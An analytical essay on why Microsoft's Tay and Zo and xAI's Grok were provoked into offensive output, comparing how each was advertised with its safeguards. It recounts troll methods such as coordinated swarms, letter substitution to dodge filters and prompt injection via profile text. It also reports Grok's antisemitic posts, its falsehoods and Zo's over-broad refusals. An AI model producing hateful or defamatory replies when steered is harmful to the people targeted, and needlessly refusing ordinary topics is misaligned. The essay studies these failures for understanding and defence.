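Microsoft at first blamed a "coordinated effort" by some users. Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). Neff and Nagy quote him as saying that "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". Lee also admitted to a "critical oversight" in preparing for this kind of attack.

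The 4chan threads support him, because people there shared a target and a method. However, the activity was only loosely organised for most of the day. BuzzFeed News reports that other people noticed and joined in, including the user who switched to the repeat game. On Twitter, anyone could see a successful provocation and copy it within seconds. A small organised group and many imitators would both produce a surge of attempts, and the available evidence does not show how many people belonged to each.

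Critics thought Microsoft was too quick to blame users. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom Tay insulted, argued that designers should ask in advance how someone could use their product to hurt people. Others pointed out that Twitter's harassment problem was already well known. Microsoft reactivated Tay a week later and soon had to take it down again.

The content of Tay's failures also seems to have depended mostly on who attacked it, and less on how it was advertised. A slogan about having no chill might invite swearing, flirting or rude jokes, but many of the posts that made Tay notorious praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust or attacked feminists, which were familiar subjects on /pol/. The advertising could still explain part of this, since London had said that Tay took positions on things.

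### How Twitter users saw Tay's personality

Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets from different users who commented on Tay's personality and actions between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes and then compared their interpretations.

They found two broad reactions to Tay. Some people saw it as a victim, a naive learner that the worst of humanity had corrupted. Some of them blamed millennials, even though Microsoft had modelled the bot on that generation. One user joked that Tay was a success because it had become "exactly like a millennial Internet troll". Others saw it as a threat and compared it to Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films.

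Microsoft intended Tay as a fun tool for young people, but many users treated it as a mirror of society or as something to experiment on. Neff and Nagy explain this gap with the idea of *imagined affordances*, the things people believe a technology will let them do. This complicates the invitation explanation. A slogan can suggest what a bot is for, but users also draw on what they have heard about AI, the company and the platform.

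The tweets cannot show whether the slogan attracted trolls. Most of the two-week period came after Tay's collapse, when commenters already knew it as the bot that had praised Hitler. Neff and Nagy do not report how common each reaction was, and they say they did not aim to explain why Tay became antisocial.

### Xiaoice's empathetic image

Microsoft launched Xiaoice in China in May 2014, almost two years before Tay. *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a companion that meets people's need for "communication, affection, and social belonging". Microsoft optimised it for long conversations, measured by the number of turns in a session. Users often turned to it after a break-up or losing a job.

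Xiaoice and Tay were both presented as cheeky young women with opinions, and Xiaoice's image differed mainly in its emphasis on listening and comfort. In *Much more than a chatbot*, Microsoft called Xiaoice "sometimes sweet, sometimes sassy" and said that it had its own opinions and disliked following commands. Neff and Nagy likewise describe it as often capricious and willing to resist the person it was talking to.

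Xiaoice's dislike of commands may have been useful, because a bot that users expect to be stubborn can refuse a request without stepping out of character. Tay's supposed lack of restraint made refusals look odd, and anyone could use its repeat function. It is unclear whether Xiaoice lacked a similar function or had one that users never made famous.

Some of the other differences between the two bots could explain Xiaoice's better treatment without any help from its image:

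- **Censorship.** Santa Clara University published a comparison of the two bots that quotes Peter Bright of Ars Technica, who suspected that China's controls on speech protected Xiaoice. Censors would delete the messages needed to teach it about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and users who kept sending them could lose their accounts.
- **Audience.** Neff and Nagy describe the Chinese networks as less public than Twitter. A troll has less to gain from a reply that few people will see.
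- **Age.** Xiaoice had an established body of users by 2016, while everyone who talked to Tay was new to it and many were testing it.
- **Language and visibility.** American reporters could read all of Tay's tweets, but most could not have followed a scandal in Chinese.

Censorship would reduce attempts, because users fear punishment, and hide successful ones, because censors remove the evidence. It explains the absence of political scandals better than the absence of sexual or insulting ones. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft had released a similar bot in Japan without seeing anything like the attack on Tay. Japan does not censor social media as China does, so censorship is probably not the only explanation.

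Xiaoice's audience was partly public, like Tay's. WeChat is mainly a private messaging service, but Xiaoice was also on Weibo, a public network much like Twitter. Shortly before Tay's launch, Fortune (2016) reported that Xiaoice was chatting with 15 million of its 40 million Weibo followers. Many people could therefore have tried to embarrass it in front of others.

Neff and Nagy conclude that the platforms' features alone cannot explain why similar code produced such different outcomes. The advertised character may have had some effect, but so may differences in local internet culture, such as the presence of 4chan. Comparing Tay with Zo, a warmer bot that Microsoft released in the same country nine months later, avoids some of these problems.

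### Zo's friendlier description and heavier defences

Microsoft began testing Zo on Kik in December 2016 and formally announced it on the 13th. Microsoft (2016) told people they could talk to it "in the same way you would interact with a friend". In a longer version of the announcement, Microsoft promised "manners and emotional expressions". Microsoft's *Video Abstract* later described Zo as having "#friendgoals", empathy and "a healthy helping of sass".

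Microsoft also wrote that Zo had "strong checks and balances in place to protect her from exploitation". This probably reassured people who remembered Tay. It also showed trolls that the company had prepared for them, which, according to the challenge explanation, makes a bot a more attractive target. Microsoft therefore presented Zo as both warm and careful.

eWeek's *Microsoft Gives Social AI Chatbots Another Try With Zo* (2016) described the launch as more cautious than Tay's. Microsoft started with a single messaging app, where an offensive reply would not appear automatically on a public timeline. A troll would have to take a screenshot and post it somewhere else.

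Zo found most of its answers by searching more than 80 million pairs of statements and replies. Its engineers had collected these from public forums, removed personal details and paraphrased the text. When a user wrote something, the system looked for similar statements, ranked them and returned one of the matching replies. An editorial team shaped Zo's personality by deleting pairs that contradicted it and promoting pairs that fitted it.

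The system routed each message to one of four kinds of processor. *Chat* processors handled ordinary conversation, *editorial* ones gave prepared answers to common questions such as Zo's age, and *skills* ran games. *Block* processors detected problematic messages and tried to change the subject. Zo temporarily stopped replying to users who repeatedly triggered the block.

The list of words and phrases that could trigger a defence soon grew to more than 100,000 entries. Words such as "sausage", "shoot" and "weed" have both innocent and objectionable uses, so the engineers had to build software that took context into account. Trolls then replaced letters with digits or agreed on substitute words, and the engineers had to detect those too. Members of the team joined communities such as 4chan to see what trolls would try next.

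The attackers in turn studied the defences. Brinkman and Grudin reproduce a 4chan post explaining how to get offensive remarks out of Zo. Its readers had worked out that the software checked messages backwards for hidden meanings, and they knew that Microsoft had discovered two of their tricks.

These defences made Zo, which Microsoft had advertised as a friend, rather prim when users brought up religion or politics. TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft’s new Zo chatbot dodges politics, doesn’t always make sense* (2016) found that Zo refused to discuss politics even after a casual mention of Donald Trump's conversation with the leader of Taiwan. If someone kept pressing a forbidden subject, it might leave with a line like "im better than u bye", according to IEEE Spectrum. The writer Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin, quoted in Wikipedia's *Zo (bot)*, complained that certain words turned Zo into "a judgmental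 little brat".

### The six-day attack

The Zo team expected a serious attack because Tay's downfall had brought the trolls so much publicity. The attack came from 4chan and a similar board, 8chan. Brinkman and Grudin write that over 900 people, coordinated on the boards, posted almost 200,000 messages to Zo in six days.

That was about twice as many messages as Tay had posted in its whole public life. The attackers sent more than 200 each on average, while the typical troll in Brinkman and Grudin's later sample had 72 exchanges with Zo in total. Fewer than one in a thousand of the bot's roughly one million users were attackers, so a company that looked only at the share of users who were hostile could easily have missed them.

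Microsoft's monitors noticed the attack when the word "Tay" suddenly grew in their word clouds, which show the most frequent words in users' messages in the largest type. Over the following days, the cloud filled with terms offensive to particular ethnic groups. Some attackers had found that Zo handled these terms badly and had told the others. The team blocked new phrases as they appeared, and the attackers paused to plan before starting again. After six days, the team had fought them off.

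Brinkman and Grudin don't give the number of offensive replies the attackers obtained, so we cannot calculate a success rate. They were also writing about their own company's product. But Microsoft kept Zo running through a much longer campaign than the one that ended Tay, which suggests that the defences had improved a lot. Zo's less public setting also helped, because a bad reply could not spread as quickly.

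### Inherited reputation

Zo was the target of a large organised attack even though Microsoft had described it warmly, writing about friendship and manners. The word "Tay" stood out in the attackers' messages at the start, before the slurs did, which suggests that many of them arrived with Microsoft's earlier bot in mind and treated Zo as its replacement.

News reports had encouraged them to see it that way. *Microsoft Debuts Another Wise-Cracking Chatbot* (Vanian, 2016) presented Zo as a second try at releasing experimental chatbots. TechCentral.ie called it a follow-up to Tay and illustrated its article with a picture of Tay, and eWeek also began with Tay's failure. A reader could learn about Tay's failure and Zo's existence in the same paragraph, possibly without seeing Microsoft's description.

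Trolls can also learn more from a predecessor's failure than from a slogan. When a company advertises a bot as edgy, users have to guess whether it will really say shocking things and whether anyone will care. After Tay, they no longer had to guess, because people had made it praise Hitler, newspapers around the world had reported it, and Microsoft had apologised. Tay's history fits the invitation explanation, because it suggested that attacks on such bots worked. It also fits the challenge explanation, because Microsoft now claimed to have fixed the problem and beating the new defences would be a greater achievement.

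The evidence has other possible explanations. Attackers may have typed "Tay" hoping Zo would say something embarrassing about it, as they might have tried any awkward subject. This would still be a consequence of Tay's fame, but a less important one. They may also have been targeting Microsoft itself, in which case any new bot from the company would have drawn the same people. And 4chan might have attacked a popular new chatbot from an unknown firm, since novelty also attracts provocation.

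The attack also doesn't show that Zo's description had no effect. Nobody knows how many people would have joined in if Microsoft had given Zo the "zero chill" slogan. The friendlier image could have discouraged ordinary users from misbehaving without deterring 900 committed trolls. The safest conclusion is that a warm description did not prevent an attack on a bot whose predecessor was notorious.

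Tay's history affected how people treated Zo, so Zo was never a fair example of what happens to a warmly advertised bot. This makes it hard to measure the effect of advertising by comparing the two. The comparison does avoid several of the problems with comparing Tay and Xiaoice, because Tay and Zo had the same maker, country and language. If the edgy slogan did contribute to Tay's collapse, it may also have indirectly harmed Zo, which Microsoft advertised quite differently.

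### What 2,000 users wanted from Zo

The siege involved a tiny minority, so it is weak evidence of how the rest of Zo's users behaved. Brinkman and Grudin examined how 2,000 people behaved when they chatted with Zo during its first year, taking 500 from each of four services: Facebook Messenger, Kik, GroupMe group chats and GroupMe direct messages. They also balanced the sample by period and by patterns of use, such as how often people came back.

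To develop categories, seven data analysts and two programme managers read 100 complete logs and summed up each user's main motive in a word or two. They wrote the descriptions on cards and grouped the cards on a whiteboard into seven motivations, which they divided into 18 narrower ones.

Three randomly chosen judges then read each person's full record and picked a motivation. If they disagreed, more judges joined, up to seven, until three agreed. The judges failed to agree on 133 people, or 6.6% of the sample. Another 26% had tried Zo so briefly that the researchers classed them as uninterested and left them out of the percentages below.

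| Motivation | What the user wanted | Share of interested users | Average exchanges per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | To chat, argue or practise English | 31.2% | 60.0 |
| Testing | To find out what Zo could do | 16.7% | 60.2 |
| Trolling | To get an embarrassing reply | 16.1% | 72.2 |
| Skills | To play games or use other functions | 11.9% | 40.0 |
| Adult | To have sexual or romantic conversations | 10.1% | 90.2 |
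| Companionship | To find friendship, comfort or advice | 9.2% | 127.0 |
| Abuse | To insult or dominate Zo in non-sexual ways | 4% | 46.0 |

The paper gives two figures for abuse, 4% and 10.1%. The 4% fits because the other six categories add up to 95.2%. The 10.1% is also the share of adult users, so someone may have copied it into the wrong row.

Sampling 500 people from each service would exaggerate the share of trolls if, for example, they were more common on one of the smaller services. The 16.1% also excludes uninterested users, and trolls made up only about 11 or 12% of the whole sample.

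The attackers from 4chan and 8chan probably account for little of this. A simple random sample of 2,000 people from a million would include only about two of them. The balancing could have raised that number, but most of the trolls in the study probably decided to provoke Zo without joining an organised campaign. So a friendly description did not prevent ordinary trolling either. We can't tell whether it reduced trolling, because nobody did the same study for Tay.

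Trolls' share of users also differs from the attempt rate, which is a share of exchanges. Multiplying each group's size by its average number of exchanges suggests that trolls accounted for about 17% of the sample's exchanges with Zo, slightly more than their share of users. But not every message from a troll was a provocation, and people in other groups sometimes provoked Zo too.

Many adult users asked Zo for sexual replies that they knew it would refuse, and some worked the refusals into their role-play as coldness that they would eventually overcome. These requests count as provocations even though the users were not trying to embarrass Microsoft. Zo's presentation as an agreeable young woman may have encouraged such requests, which would be an effect of its advertised character unrelated to edginess.

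The first three judges agreed on the motives of only 20% of users, and 30% of cases needed six or seven judges. Adding judges until three agree also makes agreement by chance more likely. Judges disagreed most about testing, which was also the motive they most often confused with trolling. Someone who asks a new chatbot about drugs may want to embarrass its maker or may just be curious, and the first few messages can look identical.

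### How trolls looked for weak points

The basic troll began with risky subjects, such as politics, drugs and race. When Zo engaged with one instead of changing the subject, the troll tried variations to get the worst possible reply. Trolls who belonged to a group then reported the weak point on social media and asked others to help. Microsoft's analysts often saw the resulting swarm as a sudden rise in the use of a problematic term, which faded once the team had blocked it.

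Finding the weak point takes many failed attempts, but copying a successful attack takes very little skill. The two rates in the formula, the number of attempts and the share that succeed, can therefore rise together until the company fixes the weak point.

The judges also found stretches of friendly conversation in some trolls' logs, which Brinkman and Grudin think may have been attempts to earn the bot's trust, or possibly just breaks from trolling. Users who raged at Zo and users who wanted sexual or romantic conversations set off more blocks than trolls did, because trolls worked to avoid the filters. A company that estimated provocation by counting blocked messages would therefore miss many of its most determined attackers.

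The researchers classed some users as *alt-right* trolls, who concentrated on race and identity politics. These users were disgusted when Zo seemed liberal and excited when it seemed racist. Some threatened to publish Microsoft employees' personal information. The group's members were among the more engaged users in the study, unlike the stereotypical troll, who drops in for a quick joke.

Some of the people who abused Zo started a normal conversation and became hostile at the slightest annoyance, while others swore at it from the beginning. When Zo stopped replying to them, they usually became angrier and carried on. This fits the idea, part of the release explanation, that refusals can increase hostility. But it does not show that a more permissive Zo would have had fewer trolls, because trolls wanted replies that Microsoft would never have allowed.

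### The cost of defending Zo

Brinkman and Grudin call the work of creating and maintaining Zo's guardrails "extremely costly" and write that it harmed the mental health of the employees who did it. People had to monitor conversations around the clock, read what trolls were planning and respond to each new trick. When Microsoft let users send pictures, some sent sexually explicit photographs. Analysts needed special training to deal with these, and engineers had to develop new models to detect them.

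Trolling also harmed other users. Zo used to offer a link to a helpline when someone mentioned suicide. Trolls discovered this and pretended to be in distress to send emergency services out on false calls. Microsoft had to withdraw the feature, even though some of the people who confided in Zo seemed isolated and emotionally vulnerable.

Any estimate of the harm from an edgy image should include this kind of damage as well as the visible failures, because a company can keep failures rare by spending more on staff, refusing innocent questions more often and removing features that trolls exploit. A bot that attracts twice as many hostile attempts as its rivals could then have no more public scandals than they do and still be much more expensive to run.

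Microsoft shut Zo down in stages between March and September 2019. Zo had held tens of millions of conversations, and millions of people had enjoyed related chatbots in Asia. But Brinkman and Grudin write that supporting users and countering bad actors was expensive, and that Microsoft never found a source of revenue to cover the cost.

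## Grok's launch messages, its written instructions and the posts of July 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI took nearly the opposite approach to Microsoft's careful presentation of Zo. xAI wrote in *Announcing Grok* (2023) that its chatbot had "a rebellious streak" and would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". Over the next three years, users repeatedly got Grok to post hateful or false text on X, and it also posted some unprompted. xAI published many of Grok's instructions during this time, so we can compare them with the personality it advertised.

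### From a witty guide to an "unhinged" mode

The launch announcement mostly promised humour. xAI wrote that it had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comic science-fiction novel, and told people who hated humour not to use it. The announcement used the word "spicy" without defining it, so readers had to guess whether it meant politics, sex or drugs. Further down the page, xAI listed resistance to adversarial attacks among its research goals, which few people attracted by the humour would have read.

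The advertising later became cruder. Musk first hinted at an "Unhinged Mode" in April 2024. According to TechCrunch's *Grok may soon get an ‘Unhinged Mode’* (2025), xAI's help page eventually described the mode's replies as "intended to be objectionable, inappropriate, and offensive", like those of an amateur comedian. By March 2025, the mode was a voice setting in the Grok app, labeled 18+. The bot's official account advertised "wild, uncensored interactions, including shouting and cursing". A milder "fun" mode kept the sarcasm of the original announcement.

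Musk also told people what to type. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Urges You To Use Grok Unhinge Mode These Holidays* describes a clip that circulated in December 2025, in which he recommended asking Grok for a "vulgar roast" (a string of comic insults) of someone at a party, then telling it to "make it even more vulgar" and "use forbidden words". *The Worst Type of “Prompt & Pray” Use Case*, by thinkingaides, says the clip came from Joe Rogan's podcast. This is the clearest invitation in Grok's advertising, because Musk named the request, explained how to escalate it and promised it would work.

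Grok did not always behave as advertised. EssentiallySports describes Musk demonstrating it on Rogan's show by asking it for jokes about transgender swimmers. Even after he asked for "more vulgar" versions, the results were inconsistent, and Rogan thought the bot had begun to "dance around it".

### How the written instructions compared

In April 2025 a user called phrawzty posted what appeared to be the app's system prompt, under the title *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]*. The prompt began by naming the model and listing its abilities, such as searching the web and analysing files. Musk was meanwhile advertising Grok as the most "based" chatbot. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains this as meaning the chatbot least compromised by liberal dogma. A plain prompt doesn't prove that the model was bland, since training can also give a model a personality.

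xAI began publishing its prompts in May 2025. The instructions for the bot that replies to posts on X described it as "extremely skeptical" and unwilling to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, as *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported. They also gave it "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". This is closer to a stern fact-checker than to a rebel with a sense of humour.

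The optional characters were much closer to the advertising. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found instructions on Grok's website for a "crazy conspiracist" who spent a lot of time on 4chan. xAI told this character to keep users engaged with follow-up questions.

The table compares the two over time.

| Period | Advertised character | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|
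| Late 2023 | Witty rebel that answers "spicy" questions | xAI had not published any |
| Spring 2025 | The most "based" chatbot, with an "unhinged" voice mode for adults | App: a plain opening list of abilities. Bot on X: sceptical, truth-seeking and neutral |
| 6–8 July 2025 | "Significantly" improved | Published: do not avoid politically incorrect claims if the evidence supports them. Unpublished: do not fear offending people, and match the tone of the post |
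| Mid-July 2025 | Truth-seeking | Form views independently of Musk, xAI and earlier versions of Grok |

In February 2025, Grok's instructions conflicted with xAI's advertising of the chatbot as fearless. Users discovered that someone had instructed it to ignore sources saying that Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who had made it without asking anyone. xAI soon reversed it.

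### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions on X by discussing claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer quotes Wired's examples, which include questions about a baseball player's salary, cuts to the Medicaid health programme and a streaming service's new name. Grok often began with the topic of the question and then changed the subject.

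xAI said that an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not say who had made the change. It promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

A change to Grok's instructions was enough to produce these failures on a large scale, without provocation from users. A person who asks about a pitcher's pay isn't trying to get a lecture on South African politics, so the attempt rate for this kind of output was probably close to zero. These replies belong in the separate count of failures that nobody sought.

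### July 2025, from announcement to shutdown

Musk was unhappy with Grok's politics at the time. The bot had stated that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, and he accused it of "parroting legacy media". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) and xAI's own statement give the following sequence:

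- On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference when they asked it questions.
- On Sunday 6 July, xAI instructed the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. It also told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased.
- At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, a separate update accidentally brought a set of old instructions back into use for the bot on X.
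- On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" (a character from the video game *Wolfenstein*) and posted antisemitic stereotypes. xAI removed Sunday's instruction about political incorrectness, and the bot stopped giving public text replies that afternoon. It briefly continued to post images.
- That night, Grok's account announced that xAI was removing posts and had acted to block hate speech before the bot posted it.
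- On Wednesday 9 July, Musk blamed the bot's willingness to follow users' prompts.
- Late on Friday 11 July, Pacific time, xAI apologised and published a longer explanation.

xAI put the duration of the faulty update at 16 hours, which would take it to about 3 p.m. on Tuesday and agrees with NPR's account of when the text replies stopped. KEYT, a Californian television station that carried CNN's coverage, reported that people could still talk to Grok privately after xAI froze its X account. The company seems to have considered the public bot to be the urgent problem.

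### Which posts users asked for

Grok complied with some requests that were plainly provocations. NPR found neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. Morrow and Eadicicco report in their CNN article, *Grok’s antisemitic outbursts reflect a problem with AI chatbots*, that several users also got it to write graphic descriptions of raping Will Stancil, a civil rights researcher.

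In another notorious exchange, Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, linked her to an apparently unrelated account and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in floods in Texas. It then pointed to the surname "Steinberg" on the account and added "every damn time". According to NPR, users asked what the phrase meant only after that, and Grok replied with stereotypes about Jews. Some of those users may have hoped for such a reply, but others may have just wanted an explanation.

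Andrew Torba, founder of the far-right social network Gab, noticed Grok's posts and wrote that "incredible things are happening". Under his post, a user asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and Grok named Hitler. The question was so leading that it is fair to call it a provocation, though the user did not explicitly ask for praise of Hitler.

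Engadget also reports that some Nazi references appeared without any prompting. Grok usually posts when someone tags it, so "without any prompting" here means that the user had not asked for that kind of content.

None of these accounts gives separate counts of solicited and unsolicited posts, and X deleted many of the posts. Screenshots can't supply those counts, because people mostly share the worst replies and may leave out the messages that led to them.

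In the surname thread, Grok made its unsolicited remark before it drew the extremists' attention. As with Tay, provocateurs probably learned more from a public failure than they could have from a slogan. Grok's own posts may have encouraged them further. The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes one in which Grok wrote that Musk's recent changes had "dialed down the woke filters". Users could easily have taken that post as an invitation, although a chatbot is an unreliable source on its own settings.

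### xAI's explanation: matching the tone of users' posts

xAI looked for the cause through *ablations*, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the behaviour changes. It blamed three of the old instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to respond like a human and keep the reply engaging.

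The effect can build up within a thread. Grok reads the earlier posts, and if they contain hate speech, the instruction to reflect their tone makes a hateful reply more likely. That reply joins the thread and can influence the next one. xAI said the instructions caused the bot to "reinforce any previously user-triggered leanings". This could explain both kinds of failure, because provocateurs would find Grok unusually easy to steer, and an innocent question in a hateful thread could get a hateful answer.

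Outsiders can't fully check xAI's explanation. Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company had promised openness after the May incident, yet people who read the public prompts in July would not have seen the instructions it later blamed. Willison had at first suspected the instructions published on Sunday. Because the two changes came so close together and the ablation results were not published, it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

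Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This explanation fits the posts about Stancil, but not the ones that users had not asked for. It also largely supports the safeguards explanation, since attackers will often succeed against a bot that complies too readily, whatever attracted them to it. xAI had advertised compliance as an advantage when it promised that Grok would answer questions that other systems rejected.

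xAI insisted that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", as The Blaze quotes it. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison cites, thought it credulous to put so much blame on a prompt. He argued that a small change to the instructions could not push other companies' models into racism and fantasies of rape, so xAI must have trained Grok with looser safety standards. Bicking offered no comparison to support this, and people have found ways to make many models misbehave. But the two accounts are compatible, because a bad instruction can trigger a failure that better training or an output filter would have stopped.

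The experts CNN interviewed had no direct knowledge of xAI's methods either. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said that words added to a prompt sometimes have little effect but can also push a model "over a tipping point". Himanshu Tyagi of the Indian Institute of Science warned that removing restrictions to make a model more fun can change other behaviour in ways developers do not understand. If Tyagi is right, making a chatbot irreverent may cause failures very different from the jokes the company intended.

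### How "MechaHitler" outlived the update

When the bot returned to X, trolls criticised the fix and called for "MechaHitler" to come back. People were now getting ideas for provocations from Grok's own notoriety, much as Zo's attackers had from Tay's.

The problem also affected users who weren't provoking Grok. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the same week, and some users asked it for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet and found the viral jokes about "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Willison quotes the new instructions, in which xAI told the model to rely on "independent analysis" and to distrust outside sources about its own identity.

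The surname problem shows how one round of failures can lead to another, even after a company has removed the original cause. A model that searches the web can find reports of its own past behaviour and treat them as facts about itself. Early provocations could therefore cause more failures later, even if users don't try more often to provoke them.

### Requests for "vulgar" posts in March 2026

In early March 2026, users on X began asking Grok for "vulgar" comments on various subjects. *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government* (Harris, 2026) reported on Sky News' analysis of the replies, which included racist and profane attacks on Islam and Hinduism. Grok also falsely blamed Liverpool fans for the 1989 Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 people died. Inquests had ruled in 2016 that the victims were unlawfully killed. When an account with Celtic branding told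 Grok not to hold back about Rangers, Celtic's Glasgow rivals, Grok blamed Rangers for the 1971 Ibrox stadium disaster.

Other posts were about the Heysel stadium disaster, the Munich air disaster and the death of the footballer Diogo Jota, according to Inside World Football's *Grok’s offensive Man Utd and Liverpool posts condemned*. X deleted some after clubs complained, but others stayed up. The British government called the posts "sickening and irresponsible". Members of parliament questioned an X executive about them, according to Carroll (2026) in *Elon Musk's X grilled over 'appalling and offensive' Grok posts on Hillsborough*.

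Users had asked for all of the reported posts, so this episode fits the invitation explanation much better than the May 2025 episode does. They requested the kind of output that Musk had recommended a few months earlier, using his word for it. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts* makes the same connection more generally, noting that Musk had often boasted about Grok's lack of propriety.

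The idea could also have come from elsewhere. "Vulgar" is an ordinary word, and once one reply had spread, people could copy the request without having heard Musk's advice. Football fans mocked each other's disasters long before Grok existed, and Harris notes that British prosecutors have pursued fans over chants about Hillsborough. The obvious way to test for an effect would be to count such requests before and after the Rogan clip, but nobody has published such a count.

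The posts also exposed a conflict between two parts of Grok's advertised character, roasting and truth-seeking. A roast exaggerates and makes things up, but a truth-seeking assistant should not blame the victims of a disaster for their own deaths. Musk had written "Only Grok speaks the truth" the day before Harris's report appeared. When people objected to the Hillsborough post, Grok called it an "exaggerated response to a user's request for vulgar football banter".

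### False posts about Musk in August 2026

In August 2026 users got Grok to accuse Musk falsely of viewing child sexual abuse material and to call for his assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) reports that they did this by manipulating the bot into repeating inflammatory text from their own profiles. *Prompt injection* means placing text, such as instructions, where a model will read it, so that the text changes what the model does. As with Tay's repeat function, users wrote the text, but it was embarrassing because it came from the bot.

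xAI had received warnings about this general kind of weakness. In December 2024 Willison described a security researcher's findings that attackers could use prompt injection to manipulate Grok's output. Because Grok's system prompt contained the user's name, handle and location, they could also write instructions that took effect only for particular people. The researcher had reported the problems to xAI, which closed the reports as merely "informational". Two months later Willison called X "one of the most hostile environments I could imagine" for such attacks, because Grok was reading posts by strangers. The 2026 weakness may have differed in its details, but it belonged to a family that the company had known about for more than a year and a half.

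The choice of target fits the challenge explanation better than the invitation explanation, because making a supposedly truth-seeking chatbot accuse its own creator of a crime is more impressive than getting an "unhinged" one to swear. But Musk's fame and his many critics could explain the choice equally well. On another occasion, users made Grok praise Musk absurdly, for example by getting it to claim that he would have built a more resilient Soviet state faster. PC Gamer reports that Musk again blamed manipulation, this time "adversarial prompting", and its writer compared this to blaming the owner of a microwave that explodes.

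### The case for a less restricted assistant

xAI's argument for Grok does not depend on swearing. In its launch announcement, the company wrote that AI tools should be useful to people "of all backgrounds and political views" and should empower users within the law. Refusals have real costs, as Zo showed when it would not discuss even a casual mention of Trump. A user who wants a frank answer about religion or a crude joke for a friend does no obvious harm to anyone, and a company that treats every such request as an attack will frustrate many people to stop a few.

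The "unhinged" mode is also easier to defend than the public posts. Adults have to choose it, and only the people listening hear its insults. Anyone can read the bot's replies on X, including the families of people who died at Hillsborough, who did not agree to be part of the joke. A company could offer the mode without allowing the public posts.

Grok has sometimes shown the independence that xAI promised. NPR reports that it called Musk the top spreader of misinformation on X, and Platformer notes that it often contradicted his views on immigration and transgender issues. In November 2026 it criticised Musk for being friendly on X with a man described as a Nazi in *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026). A more cautious assistant might have declined to comment on its owner.

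However, xAI's edits to the instructions weaken its claim to neutrality. The New York Times tested how successive prompts changed Grok's answers, in results summarised by The Decoder. After the July instruction about political incorrectness, Grok reversed its answer on political violence and associated the left with more incidents. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, though it still leaned left on topics such as abortion. The evidence on political violence had not changed in those few days, so it is hard to call the reversal truth-seeking.

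xAI deserves some credit for publishing Grok's prompts, since this let outsiders notice changes that most companies keep private. xAI has a public collection of the prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, but in April 2026 Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI lab publishing the system prompts for its chat products. It is therefore unclear which instructions Grok was following during the 2026 episodes.

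A permissive design also makes the remaining limits harder to enforce. Riana Pfefferkorn, a technology policy researcher at Stanford, told Business Insider that a company which doesn't "draw a hard line at anything unpleasant" will face more grey areas. She was discussing sexual content, but the point applies to insults too. If xAI wants Grok to write vulgar roasts of a football club but leave out its dead players, the model has to distinguish acceptable insults from unacceptable ones every time.

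### Whether the advertising or the safeguards mattered more

xAI was already selling Grok as a rebel when the failures of May and July 2025 began, and it did not stop afterwards. In both months, the failures started within hours of a change to the bot's instructions or code and subsided after xAI intervened. This is good evidence that instructions and safeguards determined how often Grok failed. It is much weaker evidence about attempts, because a constant slogan could have kept attracting provocateurs whose requests mostly failed until the instructions changed.

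The advertised character may also have influenced the instructions xAI's employees wrote for Grok, including the line about not being afraid to offend people. If so, it contributed to the July failures whether or not users had read any advertisements. The invitation explanation leaves out this influence, which would make hostile requests succeed more often without necessarily changing what users attempt.

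The requests of March 2026 are the best evidence of an effect on users, and Musk kept setting an example after the complaints about them. On 29 August 2026 he asked Grok to roast the singer Billie Eilish over her criticism of capitalism, as PinkNews' *Elon Musk publicly asks Grok for ‘vulgar’ roast of Billie Eilish* (2026) reported. He asked in an ordinary reply on X, outside the adults-only voice mode, so users who saw it had good reason to think such requests were welcome there.

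xAI's invitation to users and Grok's weak safeguards probably both contributed to the vulgar posts, but xAI could have reduced the damage without changing Grok's image. During the same days in March, Sky News found that Grok did not reply to some requests for "vulgar" comments, possibly because xAI had begun to block certain terms.

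## What users asked Grok in public on X

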